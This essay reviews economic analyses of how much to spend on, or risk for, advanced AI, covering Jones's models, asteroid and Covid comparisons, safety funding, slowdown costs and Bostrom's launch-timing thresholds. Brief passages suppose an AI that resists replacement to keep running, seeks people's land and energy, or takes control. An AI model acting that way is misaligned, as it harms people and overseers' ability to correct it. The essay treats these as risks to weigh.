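Jones opens his paper by comparing AI risk with Covid-19, an argument that doesn't depend on his model. The United States lost about 4 percent of GDP as people and governments reacted to the virus, which killed about 0.3 percent of the population. Many AI researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 0.3 percent, so he suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

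Taken literally, the comparison supports a smaller budget than his model does. Losing 4 percent of GDP costs each person about $3,400. If that loss prevented a further 0.3 percent of people from dying, Americans paid about $1.1 million per life saved, roughly a ninth of the usual VSL. At that price, eliminating a 1 percent risk would justify spending 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years. Eliminating only a third of the risk would justify spending about 0.4 percent a year.

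There are good reasons not to take it literally. The 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the response, and does not directly measure how many the response saved. Much of the GDP was lost because people stayed at home to protect themselves, rather than through a collective decision. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues calculated that society would give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44 percent of people.

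Lashkari points out that Covid deaths were visible and the costs of responding were well defined, whereas both the danger from AI and the remedy are speculative. He suggests climate change as another comparison and cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting and preventing it. An AI safety budget of 1 percent of GDP would be very large, but by that estimate the country already spends about as much on another long-term threat.

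### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that people who stay at home during a pandemic mostly protect themselves, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. A country that prevents extinction protects everyone else as well. She looks instead at asteroids, which could also kill everybody, and works out how much the United States has paid per life:

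1. Without any defence, the chance that an asteroid destroys the United States or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million each year.
2. NASA's work since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid, has perhaps halved that risk. Over ten years, this is a cut of about 1.2 in 100,000.
3. For 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation.
4. At a generous estimate of $3 billion, the cost is around $0.75 million per life.

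That is a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses. Chevalier's halving is a guess, and she notes that the cost per life would be higher if the mission went better than planners had expected or if she counted later monitoring costs. Her calculation also gives the average cost of saving a life, but the best budget depends on the cost of saving the last one.

Low spending might mean that people mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths, or that voters can't judge whether a government is doing enough about a very unlikely disaster. The second explanation fits the polling better. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not work on it.

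Even at $0.75 million per life, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion of AI measures would break even if they lowered the risk by 1 in 7,000. A budget of 1 percent of GDP would have to lower it by more than a full percentage point. The value per life implied by past government spending on preventing extinction is therefore high enough to justify a modest AI safety programme, but it would justify a very large one only if the risk is high.

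### Current spending and room to grow

A 2025 newspaper column, reprinted by DT Next as *Future-proofing*, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. That was 0.03 percent of the budget Jones recommended. The estimate is now badly out of date. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what 13 philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The amounts add up to about $0.57 billion and $1.85 billion, respectively.

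The 2026 total of $1.85 billion is rough. It counts some money twice because funders give to one another. More than half of it is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, which covers all catastrophic risks, not just those from AI. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience. But the total leaves out governments and the safety teams inside AI companies, so actual spending could be well above $1.85 billion. Philanthropic spending is about 0.6 percent of Jones's $310 billion budget, but his budget covers all of these sources, so the shortfall is smaller than that percentage suggests.

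Money can also arrive faster than people can use it well. If giving tripled every year, as it did between 2025 and 2026, it would take almost five years to reach $310 billion, whereas Jones's model assumes full spending from the first year. If each safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 of them, about 20 times the number of AI researchers that AI Impacts invited to its latest survey. Computing and security could use some of the money sooner because they need fewer new specialists.

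The funders' experience is mixed. Coefficient made a single grant of $160 million in July and is looking for founders of new safety organisations, some of which could receive more than $200 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk, recommended $63 million in its main round this year, having expected to give $14 million to $28 million. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on the team that will distribute its AI resilience money.

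So the best budget this year may be much lower than the best budget in 2030, and some of this year's money should go towards training people and building organisations. Badly chosen spending could also increase the risk, a possibility that Jones's curve rules out. For example, safety grants can train people who go on to build more powerful systems.

### What the same money buys in global health

Some critics accept the calculations but think the money would do more good elsewhere. A commenter on a forum post about Jones's paper pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times cheaper than a $10 million VSL, so a programme can pass a US cost-benefit test and still save far fewer lives than the same money would if given to these charities.

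A fair comparison counts everyone the safety programme would save, not only Americans. If a global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, so Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package costs at most $80,000 per life saved. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point cut, it costs at most $16,000. The package still costs 3 to 16 times as much per life saved as the best charities, rather than 2,000 times as much.

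Spending $10 billion on global health at $5,000 per life saved would save 2 million people. To save as many on average, the AI measures would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. This is 26 times the reduction of 1 in 65,000 needed to pass the US test. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe this decade might well believe the measures could achieve this, since they would need to remove only one part in 250 of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, the measures would have to remove 40 percent of it, and global health is clearly the better choice.

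In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) agreed with the objection but replied that Jones was using the values that US agencies apply to their own policies, in order to persuade policymakers. This is a fair description of Jones's paper. A government that already pays millions of dollars per life for safer roads has no good reason to refuse to pay as much per life for AI safety. But a philanthropist who can give the money to anyone should use the stricter comparison.

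The $5,000 figure would not hold for very large sums either. Spending $400 billion over a decade at that price would mean saving 8 million lives a year, more than the number of children who die each year before the age of five. The best charities would run out of cheap ways to save lives long before then, so they are a better alternative to spending another billion dollars on AI safety than to spending another trillion.

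### Can money help without a slowdown?

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that spending on safety would reduce the risk much. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI development dramatically, and that society won't do this because AI is too valuable. But he also thinks that because AI is so valuable, a superintelligence would have no reason to attack people. The usual fear, as he describes it, is that it would kill people because they threatened its existence, and he argues that people have no reason to threaten something so useful to them.

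The second argument assumes that self-defence would be an AI's only motive. The standard reply to Thompson's zinc example is that an AI might also want the land and energy that people use. Companies replace useful models whenever they have better ones, so a model that wanted to keep running could have something to fear even if nobody wanted to give up AI. Gans agrees that malicious people could use AI to do great harm before any superintelligence exists, and he wants more attention paid to that danger, which safety spending can address.

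His first argument is harder to dismiss. Lashkari similarly notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Testing a model before release takes time, and strict security slows research. Some work, such as research into how neural networks reach their answers, needn't delay anything. But if Gans is right that only a slowdown would reduce the risk by much, most of the cost is the income and growth that people would lose while they waited, and the safety budget is a small part.

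## Counting the income and growth lost to a slowdown

The income that people lose during a slowdown is easy to overstate. Suppose AI would permanently raise output by 20 percent as soon as it arrived. If it arrives in 2031 instead of 2030, people miss the extra output in 2030 but have it in every later year. The delay costs 20 percent of one year's output, or about $6.2 trillion for the United States. Counting a 20 percent loss in every future year would give the cost of a permanent ban instead.

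The same rule works for a gain that builds up slowly. If AI adds 2 percentage points to output each year for ten years and then stops, a one-year delay leaves output 2 points lower in each of ten years, which again adds up to 20 percent of one year's output. Ignoring discounting and other growth:

**Cost of a delay = final gain in yearly output × length of the delay in years**

Some losses from a slowdown are permanent. If AI permanently raises annual growth from 2 to 10 percent, a one-year delay leaves output about 7 percent lower in every later year. People reach each level of income nine or ten months late, although they will still be far richer than anyone is now. The loss is also permanent for people who die before the benefits arrive, for a country that loses its lead to a rival, and for everyone if a temporary pause turns into a ban.

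On the other hand, companies are still learning to use existing models, and they could keep doing so during a pause in training stronger ones. If existing models would eventually supply 8 of the 20 points, a one-year pause postpones only the other 12, and the cost falls to $3.7 trillion.

### How much output is at stake

Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is near the low end, with AI raising productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years. Jones has considered growth of 10 percent a year. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) cites a 2021 report in which Tom Davidson tentatively gave a 30 percent chance that growth exceeds 30 percent a year for at least ten years before 2100.

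*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a research review, describes AI's projected effect on GDP growth as highly uncertain and notes that economists have done little to test their models against data.

The table applies the rule to US output of $31 trillion. The last column values the same loss with the curvature of utility set at 2.

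| What AI does | Final gain over output without AI | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost at a curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises output by 0.71% over ten years | 0.71% | $0.2 trillion | 0.7% of a year's consumption |
| Raises output by 20% | 20% | $6.2 trillion | 17% |
| Raises growth from 2% to 10% for ten years | 113% | $35 trillion | 53% |
| Raises growth from 2% to 30% for ten years | 1,031% | $320 trillion | 91% |

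Explosive growth would produce enormous dollar gains, but most of them would go to people already several times as rich as Americans are today. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, a year of unlimited consumption is worth only one extra year of consumption at today's level. The loss from a one-year delay therefore can't exceed one year of today's consumption, however fast AI would make the economy grow.

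GDP can also rise while people become worse off. The 2026 review cites a calculation by Acemoglu in which harmful uses of AI, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, raise GDP by 2 percent and lower welfare by 0.72 percent. Postponing those uses would be a benefit of the slowdown.

### Who goes without

A slowdown affects customers first, and how much they lose depends on how AI companies use their computing power. In Gan's model, a company running at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, and the value of its services rises with the square root of that power. If it stopped all research and devoted all its computing power to customers, its services would at first be worth about 50 percent more, but customers would wait longer for better models. If it instead moved computing power into safety research, customers could lose a lot. Under one such policy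 in the model, they lose all the value of the services for two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because most of that value comes late.

The rest of the cost depends on who would have received the income. The 2026 review cites work suggesting that advanced AI could make labour's share of income collapse, even if wages rise. Much of the postponed income would then have gone to owners of capital, while workers whom AI would replace keep their pay for another year. Giving more weight to a poor person's dollar would lower the estimated cost of such a delay, unless governments would have taxed and redistributed the gains. But if AI would have raised incomes in poor countries, each dollar postponed there is a bigger loss than in the United States.

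### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs higher income against the chance that AI kills everyone. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI, and each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones admits that his risk figures are "completely made up", but the model is useful for showing what determines whether the extra income is worth the risk.

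Society should keep the AI running until

**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk**

Jones puts the left side at about 6 for an average American today. The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and at some point further growth no longer justifies the risk. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility:

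- With a curvature of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, people have to become 55 times as rich before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a 33 percent risk of extinction.
- With a curvature of 2, they stop when they are 57 percent richer, after 4.5 years and a 4 percent risk.
- With a curvature of 3, they stop after 2.4 years and a 2 percent risk.

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the right side falls to 5, and society should never start.

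Richer people would accept less risk than poorer people. At a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone who consumes twice the US average values a year of life at 13 times their own consumption, so they would refuse to start. Someone who consumes half the average would want to continue for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent risk.

Jones's second model is a single decision. Society either adopts AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. The largest acceptable risk is easiest to derive when AI would bring unlimited consumption and the economy would otherwise stand still:

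1. Set present consumption at 1 and the utility of being dead at 0. A year of life today is then worth 6.
2. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1 ÷ consumption. It equals 6 today and can never exceed 7.
3. Refusing AI gives 6 a year. Accepting it gives 7 a year, but only if people survive.
4. If the risk is p, accepting is better when (1 − p) × 7 is more than 6. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1/7, or about 14 percent.

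With a curvature of 3, utility can't exceed 6.5, and the limit is 1/13, or about 8 percent.

These limits are too high if the economy would grow without AI. Jones assumes it would grow 2 percent a year, so people would gradually approach the ceiling even if they refused the gamble. He discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year, with 1 percent for pure time preference (net of births) and 1 percent for ordinary mortality. The limit then falls to 7.1 percent at a curvature of 2 and 2.6 percent at a curvature of 3.

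| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones doesn't report results for a curvature of 1.5, but the figures in that row follow from his formula. That value matters because *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) uses it as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Lowering the curvature from 2 to 1.5 doubles the risk that is acceptable in exchange for 10 percent growth. In slides from 2025, Jones gives a stricter limit on acceptable risk of 2 percent or less for a curvature of either 2 or 3.

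With logarithmic utility (a curvature of exactly 1), unlimited consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility in extreme cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide at a curvature of 1, above which society should accept very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

The ceiling is uncertain. Philip Trammell, in work Houlden cites, points out that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it did 1,000 years ago because there are more things to buy. AI could invent more of them, and if that raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the simple limit would rise from 14 percent to 25 percent.

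### When AI also lowers mortality

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Jones considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 200. The discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent because people are less likely to die before they can enjoy the future. That makes a constant stream of welfare worth a third more, so society would accept a 25 percent risk of losing it all even if AI added nothing to income. Including the extra income raises this to the 26.5 to 29 percent in the table.

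Each individual in the model considers dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe equally bad, so only the total risk of death matters. Jones recognises that many people consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who agrees should set the limit on acceptable AI risk lower.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable risk. When Jones cuts the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the limit for unlimited consumption at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality. The 91 percent figure is partly due to lower mortality making the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example without this permanently faster growth. The same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population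 doubles, and someone who adds up everybody's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

The mortality results compare AI with a world in which the death rate never falls. Ordinary medicine would probably lower the death rate somewhat, which would reduce the acceptable risk. A temporary slowdown also differs from that world because it delays the longer lives rather than ruling them out.

### A delay has a lower bar to clear

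Jones's limits apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. He notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. A society that would accept a 1 percent risk rather than never have AI could still do better by waiting a year.

We can use Jones's second model to calculate how far a one-year delay must lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. Suppose that launching AI now carries a one-time risk of 1 percent and brings 10 percent growth, while the economy grows at 2 percent during the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 0.82 percent or less at a curvature of 2, or to 0.91 percent or less at a curvature of 3. With logarithmic utility, the risk has to fall to 0.29 percent, because the lost growth is worth much more. If AI would also halve the death rate, waiting would delay that benefit, so the risk would have to fall to 0.36 percent even at a curvature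 of 2.

Houlden adds growth outside AI and progress on safety to Jones's first model. With almost logarithmic utility, allowing for 2 percent growth without AI shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. He then tests a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. The pause lowers the risk by a twentieth or a tenth.

The pause's effect on total welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. It raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause removes a tenth of the risk. Low curvature makes lost income matter more, but it still helps because it makes society run the AI for longer, so people benefit from the lower yearly risk for longer.

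Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause and at first found that it was often zero. In August 2025, Houlden reported a mistake in the code and said the corrected code gave pauses above zero in some of those cases. The original table is therefore not reliable evidence against pausing.

These models assume that society knows the risk before it decides. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that may turn out to be good or bad and that nobody can reverse. People learn about it both by expanding it and by waiting. Holding back loses some gains in the meantime if the technology is good, but it lets people stop at a safer level if the technology is bad. An analysis that counts only the postponed income leaves out the value of being able to stop.

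### Could a slowdown make people less safe?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology down often raises the long-run risk of extinction. Their argument is strongest for a state hazard, a risk that builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. Suppose humanity has to get through a stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year before it reaches safety. If that takes 20 years, the total risk is 18 percent. If growth is twice as fast, it takes 10 years and the risk is only about 10 percent. Stopping partway would be worst, since people would face the hazard indefinitely.

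Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises as dangerous technologies appear and later falls as society spends more on controlling them. If curvature is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that rising research spending on alternative energy may be an example of richer societies putting more weight on safety.

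A critic in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that speeding up makes sense if the most dangerous period is dangerous enough. This is a good objection if people can stop before reaching that period. A world with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would last 1,000 years on average, and many people would prefer that to a large risk in the next decade. But if people have to go through the period anyway, a higher hazard is more reason to get through it quickly.

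A short delay has only a small effect on humanity's chance of long-run survival. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, that chance is 65 percent, and the risk of existential catastrophe is currently 0.1 percent a year. Jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology for a year would lower it by about 0.065 points. A one-year AI pause would let most other technology keep advancing, so if it lowered the risk from AI by 0.1 points, it would probably improve the odds of survival.

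Speed matters less for a step hazard, which comes from each advance to a more powerful technology. If every advance carries a fixed risk, making the same advances more slowly leaves the total risk unchanged, and only stopping avoids it. If making several advances at once adds to the danger, going slower is safer unless governments respond to a faster pace with much stricter safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the overall effect is ambiguous here. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, still concludes in its abstract that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero.

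That conclusion is about technology as a whole, but most proposals for an AI slowdown would slow capabilities and let safety research continue. An example in the 2024 paper shows how much this matters: if protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, the chance of long-run survival falls to zero.

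## Counting years of life, and whether health measures carry over

The VSL is the same for every death, whether the person had two years left or sixty. Much of the benefit people hope for from advanced AI is longer life, so some analysts count years of life instead of deaths. Their methods come from health economics, where a typical question is whether a health service should pay for a new cancer drug.

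### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gives full health a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. A drug that gives a patient ten more years at a weight of 0.7 adds 7 QALYs, and one that raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years adds 3.

The weights come from surveys. In a time trade-off, researchers ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in their present condition. Someone who answers eight gives that condition a weight of 0.8. In a standard gamble, researchers ask what risk of death people would accept from a treatment that otherwise restores full health. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 20 percent also gives their condition a weight of 0.8.

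Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a time trade-off study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which implies that they value a year in their present condition at 0.92 or more of a year in excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up more.

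Health services then have to decide how much to pay for a QALY. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 for new medicines. Until April 2026 the range was £20,000 to £30,000, and NICE had not formally raised it since it was founded in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. A medicine whose cost per QALY is below the range should normally get approval. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that within the range NICE also considers other factors, such as how innovative the medicine is, and that above the range it does not regard the medicine as cost-effective. For ultra-rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000.

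Thresholds like these help a health service share out a limited budget, but they don't measure what a year of life is worth to the person living it. The British government raised the range alongside a trade deal, and NICE said the aim was to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy.

The usual American figure of $50,000 has even less behind it. Shulman and Thornley note that it has no particular moral significance and that more principled estimates are higher. They use the updated figure of $100,000 to check their result for a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe:

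1. Americans have about 14.6 billion years of life ahead of them, or roughly 44 years each.
2. A catastrophe that kills five-ninths of them would destroy 8.1 billion of those years.
3. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.1 million years in expectation.
4. At $100,000 each, those years are worth $810 billion.
5. Discounting over ten years at 7 percent reduces this to about $412 billion.

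The result is lower than the $646 billion they get from the VSL because 44 years at $100,000 come to $4.4 million per life rather than $7 million. It is still just above the package's $400 billion budget. But the calculation gives every year a weight of 1, as if all Americans were in full health until they died. If the average weight were 0.85, the benefit would be $350 billion, which is less than the budget but more than the $320 billion of costs they itemise.

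NICE's thresholds could support either verdict. The top of its standard range is about $47,000 per QALY at $1.35 to the pound, which would make the benefit $195 billion. The bottom of its range for ultra-rare diseases would make the benefit $556 billion. An analyst who borrows a health threshold therefore has to explain why that one is the right comparison.

### Accept or refuse

Bostrom asks whether people alive today would live longer on average if somebody launched a superintelligence. He takes the person-affecting view and leaves later generations for future work. In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch now or never.

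He assumes that people have 40 years left on average if nobody launches. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30. If a launch goes well, he assumes that new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). He considers this conservative, since a superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections.

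Suppose that the launch kills everyone immediately with probability x. It raises life expectancy if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The general version allows for different death rates and for life getting better or worse:

**x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)**

Here m₀ is the yearly hazard of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch. The quality weights for life before and after the launch are q₀ and q₁. With a constant hazard, life expectancy is 1 ÷ m, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m₀ of 1/40 and an m₁ of 1/1,400.

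The result depends heavily on how many years a successful launch adds. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. The limit then falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years left | Highest acceptable risk, 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as now | 94.3% | None |
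| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Somebody who thinks the very long life is probably fantasy, but gives it a small chance, will still get a much higher limit. If a successful launch would usually add 20 years but had a 1 percent chance of giving people 1,400, the limit would rise from 33 to 46 percent.

Bostrom's limits apply to the risk that everyone dies. A misaligned AI might instead take control and leave people alive, which is also a catastrophe under the definitions in several of the surveys. In his formula, this would count as a successful launch with a lower quality of life. The table's first row shows that the lower quality matters little if people then live for 1,400 years, which is a reason to be careful about applying his limits to a forecast that includes loss of control.

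The model also assumes that life expectancy stays at 40 years if nobody launches. If ordinary medicine would add 20 years anyway, the limit in the pessimistic case is zero, because superintelligence then adds no extra years. In the optimistic case, the limit falls only to 96 percent.

### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom uses the daily figure to show that a world without superintelligence isn't safe. Delaying AI adds only the deaths that AI would have prevented, so the daily figure is not the death toll of a day's delay.

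Suppose AI would prevent another 5 percent of deaths each year for ten years, until it prevented half of them. A one-year delay would lead to about 3.1 million more deaths a year for ten years, or 31 million in total. If existing AI models could achieve 10 percentage points of that 50-point reduction, and people kept using them during a pause, the total would be about 25 million.

Slow medical progress delays the losses without reducing them, as with income. Bostrom expects systems just short of human level to lower death rates slowly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. If treatments designed by a superintelligence also needed trials, someone who died of cancer the week after the launch would have died with or without a delay.

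Thirty-one million people are about 0.4 percent of the world's population. If every death counts equally, a one-year delay would therefore have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. Using all 62 million deaths would double that threshold.

Bostrom's hazard of 1/40 further exaggerates the harm of delay. It implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which is about 200 million people, or 550,000 a day. That is more than three times the true number. Real death rates are low for the young and rise with age, while the model gives everyone the same hazard at every age. The constant hazard doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the average number of years left. But it overstates the deaths during a short delay by the same factor.

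### Are 1,400 years worth 35 times as much as 40?

The 97 percent limit assumes that value is proportional to years of life, so a person's thousandth year is worth as much to them now as their next year. QALY calculations usually make the same assumption, which causes little error for a treatment that adds five years.

Over longer periods, few people's choices fit the assumption that every year of life is worth the same. Someone with 40 years left who valued every year equally would accept a coin toss that meant dying at once on tails and living another 80 years on heads. Bostrom thinks few people would accept this, even with an extra year of life or $10,000 added to the prize. He therefore makes each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before. The value of living x years becomes proportional to x^(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the curvature.

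He takes γ from surveys in health economics, which typically give 0.15 to 0.35, and uses 0.26 as his middle value. That is far below the curvature of 1 to 3 that economists use for income. Bostrom builds curvature into his models of when to launch. Adding it to the simple choice between launching and never launching, with no change in quality of life, gives

**x < 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)^(1 − γ)**

The table shows the limits and how long a life the coin toss would have to offer before someone with 40 years left would accept it.

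| Curvature over years | Limit, 1,400 years left | Limit, 60 years left | Prize needed to accept a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% | 80 years |
| 0.15 | 95% | 29% | 90 years |
| 0.26 | 93% | 26% | 102 years |
| 0.35 | 90% | 23% | 116 years |
| 0.5 | 83% | 18% | 160 years |
| 0.8 | 51% | 8% | 1,280 years |

The last two rows are illustrations outside the range that the surveys support. Readers can use the final column to check their own attitude to risk. Anyone who would refuse to toss a coin between immediate death and 1,400 more years has a curvature above 0.8, and their highest acceptable risk is below 50 percent. That limit falls to zero as curvature approaches 1.

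The surveys cover lifespans that people can imagine, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds for lifespans of centuries. Health economists have also fitted an exponential curve, on which extra years eventually add almost nothing. Bostrom uses it only as a check, because the power curve typically fits the data better, though the data cover only ordinary lifespans. If both curves have a curvature of 0.26 at 40 years, the power curve gives a limit of 93 percent and the exponential curve gives 77 percent.

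Discounting has a larger effect than either. If people discount later years of life by 3 percent per year, a rate Bostrom uses in later models, the limit falls from 97 percent to 44 percent with no curvature. Adding a curvature of 0.26 lowers it to 35 percent. Someone who quotes the 97 percent figure is therefore assuming that people care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about one now.

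A more extreme view is that a life can be full, so that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. Bostrom disagrees, arguing that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and that a healthy 90-year-old with healthy friends would have plenty to live for. The hospital patients' answers partly support him, since the patients were over 80 and still unwilling to trade away much time. But the answers were about the next year of life, so they aren't evidence of how much people would risk for a ninth century of life.

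### Quality above full health

Full health is the maximum on the usual QALY scale. Bostrom's models go beyond this maximum by allowing life after superintelligence to be two or ten times as good as life now. For AI to double the quality of life in this sense, people would have to be willing to give up 40 years of their present life for 20 years of the new one.

The hospital patients were reluctant to make even much smaller trades. More than two-thirds valued excellent health at no more than 12/11 of their present condition, or about 9 percent more. The patients were very old and ill enough to be in hospital, so most had a lot of health to gain. The surveys behind QALYs therefore provide no evidence for a weight of 2, and a weight of 10 is an assumption. A rich and peaceful world would offer more than health, though, so Bostrom could still be right that it would be many times better.

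The weight given to quality of life matters most when AI adds few years. If people gain 20 years, doubling the quality of life raises the limit from 33 to 67 percent, while a 9 percent improvement raises it only to 39 percent. With 1,400 years at stake, the limit is close to 100 percent whichever weight one chooses.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares developing AI to heart surgery, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. In his analogy, the patient has advanced coronary disease and will probably die within months without an operation. The operation could kill him, but if it succeeds he will have many more years in better health. Whether he should have it depends on how he feels about risk, how much better he would feel afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

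The analogy correctly implies that refusing has a downside. A Russian roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, while everyone now alive will eventually die without better medicine. But the analogy also suggests an urgency that most people don't face. The formula depends only on the ratio between the two lifespans, so it treats a person with 40 years left who could have 1,400 the same as a patient with six months left who could have 17 and a half years. It implies that both should accept a risk of death of up to 97 percent, and assuming diminishing returns to extra years of life, in the form Bostrom uses, lowers that limit equally for both. Many people would find this risk reasonable for the dying patient but absurd for a healthy 30-year-old.

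A patient can also refuse treatment, and in *Full speed ahead!* the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He opens another paper with a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car (*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström 2025). The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Häggström expects that most people would also refuse to risk an AI apocalypse for a life of 1,000 years, whether the risk was 95 percent or 1 percent, though he cites no survey. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, because requiring that would amount to a ban.

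Medical ethics would demand more than a majority, because doctors can't operate on a competent adult who refuses, however many other patients agree. If 60 percent of people voted to launch, about 3.2 billion others would face the risk without having agreed to it. Waiting also imposes a choice on people, since a dying patient who wants to take the gamble can't take it alone. If AI offered everyone 20 more years, an 80-year-old with eight years left would gain on average at any risk below 71 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25 percent. No launch date suits both, and averaging their remaining years obscures this conflict.

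Health economists also assume that patients' outcomes are largely independent. If 1,000 people have an operation with a 3 percent death rate, about 30 of them die and the other 970 survive. Surgeons learn from the deaths, and the families of the dead are still alive. Averages are a sensible guide to a policy that applies to thousands of separate cases, but a launch that could kill everyone is a single case, and if it did, nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

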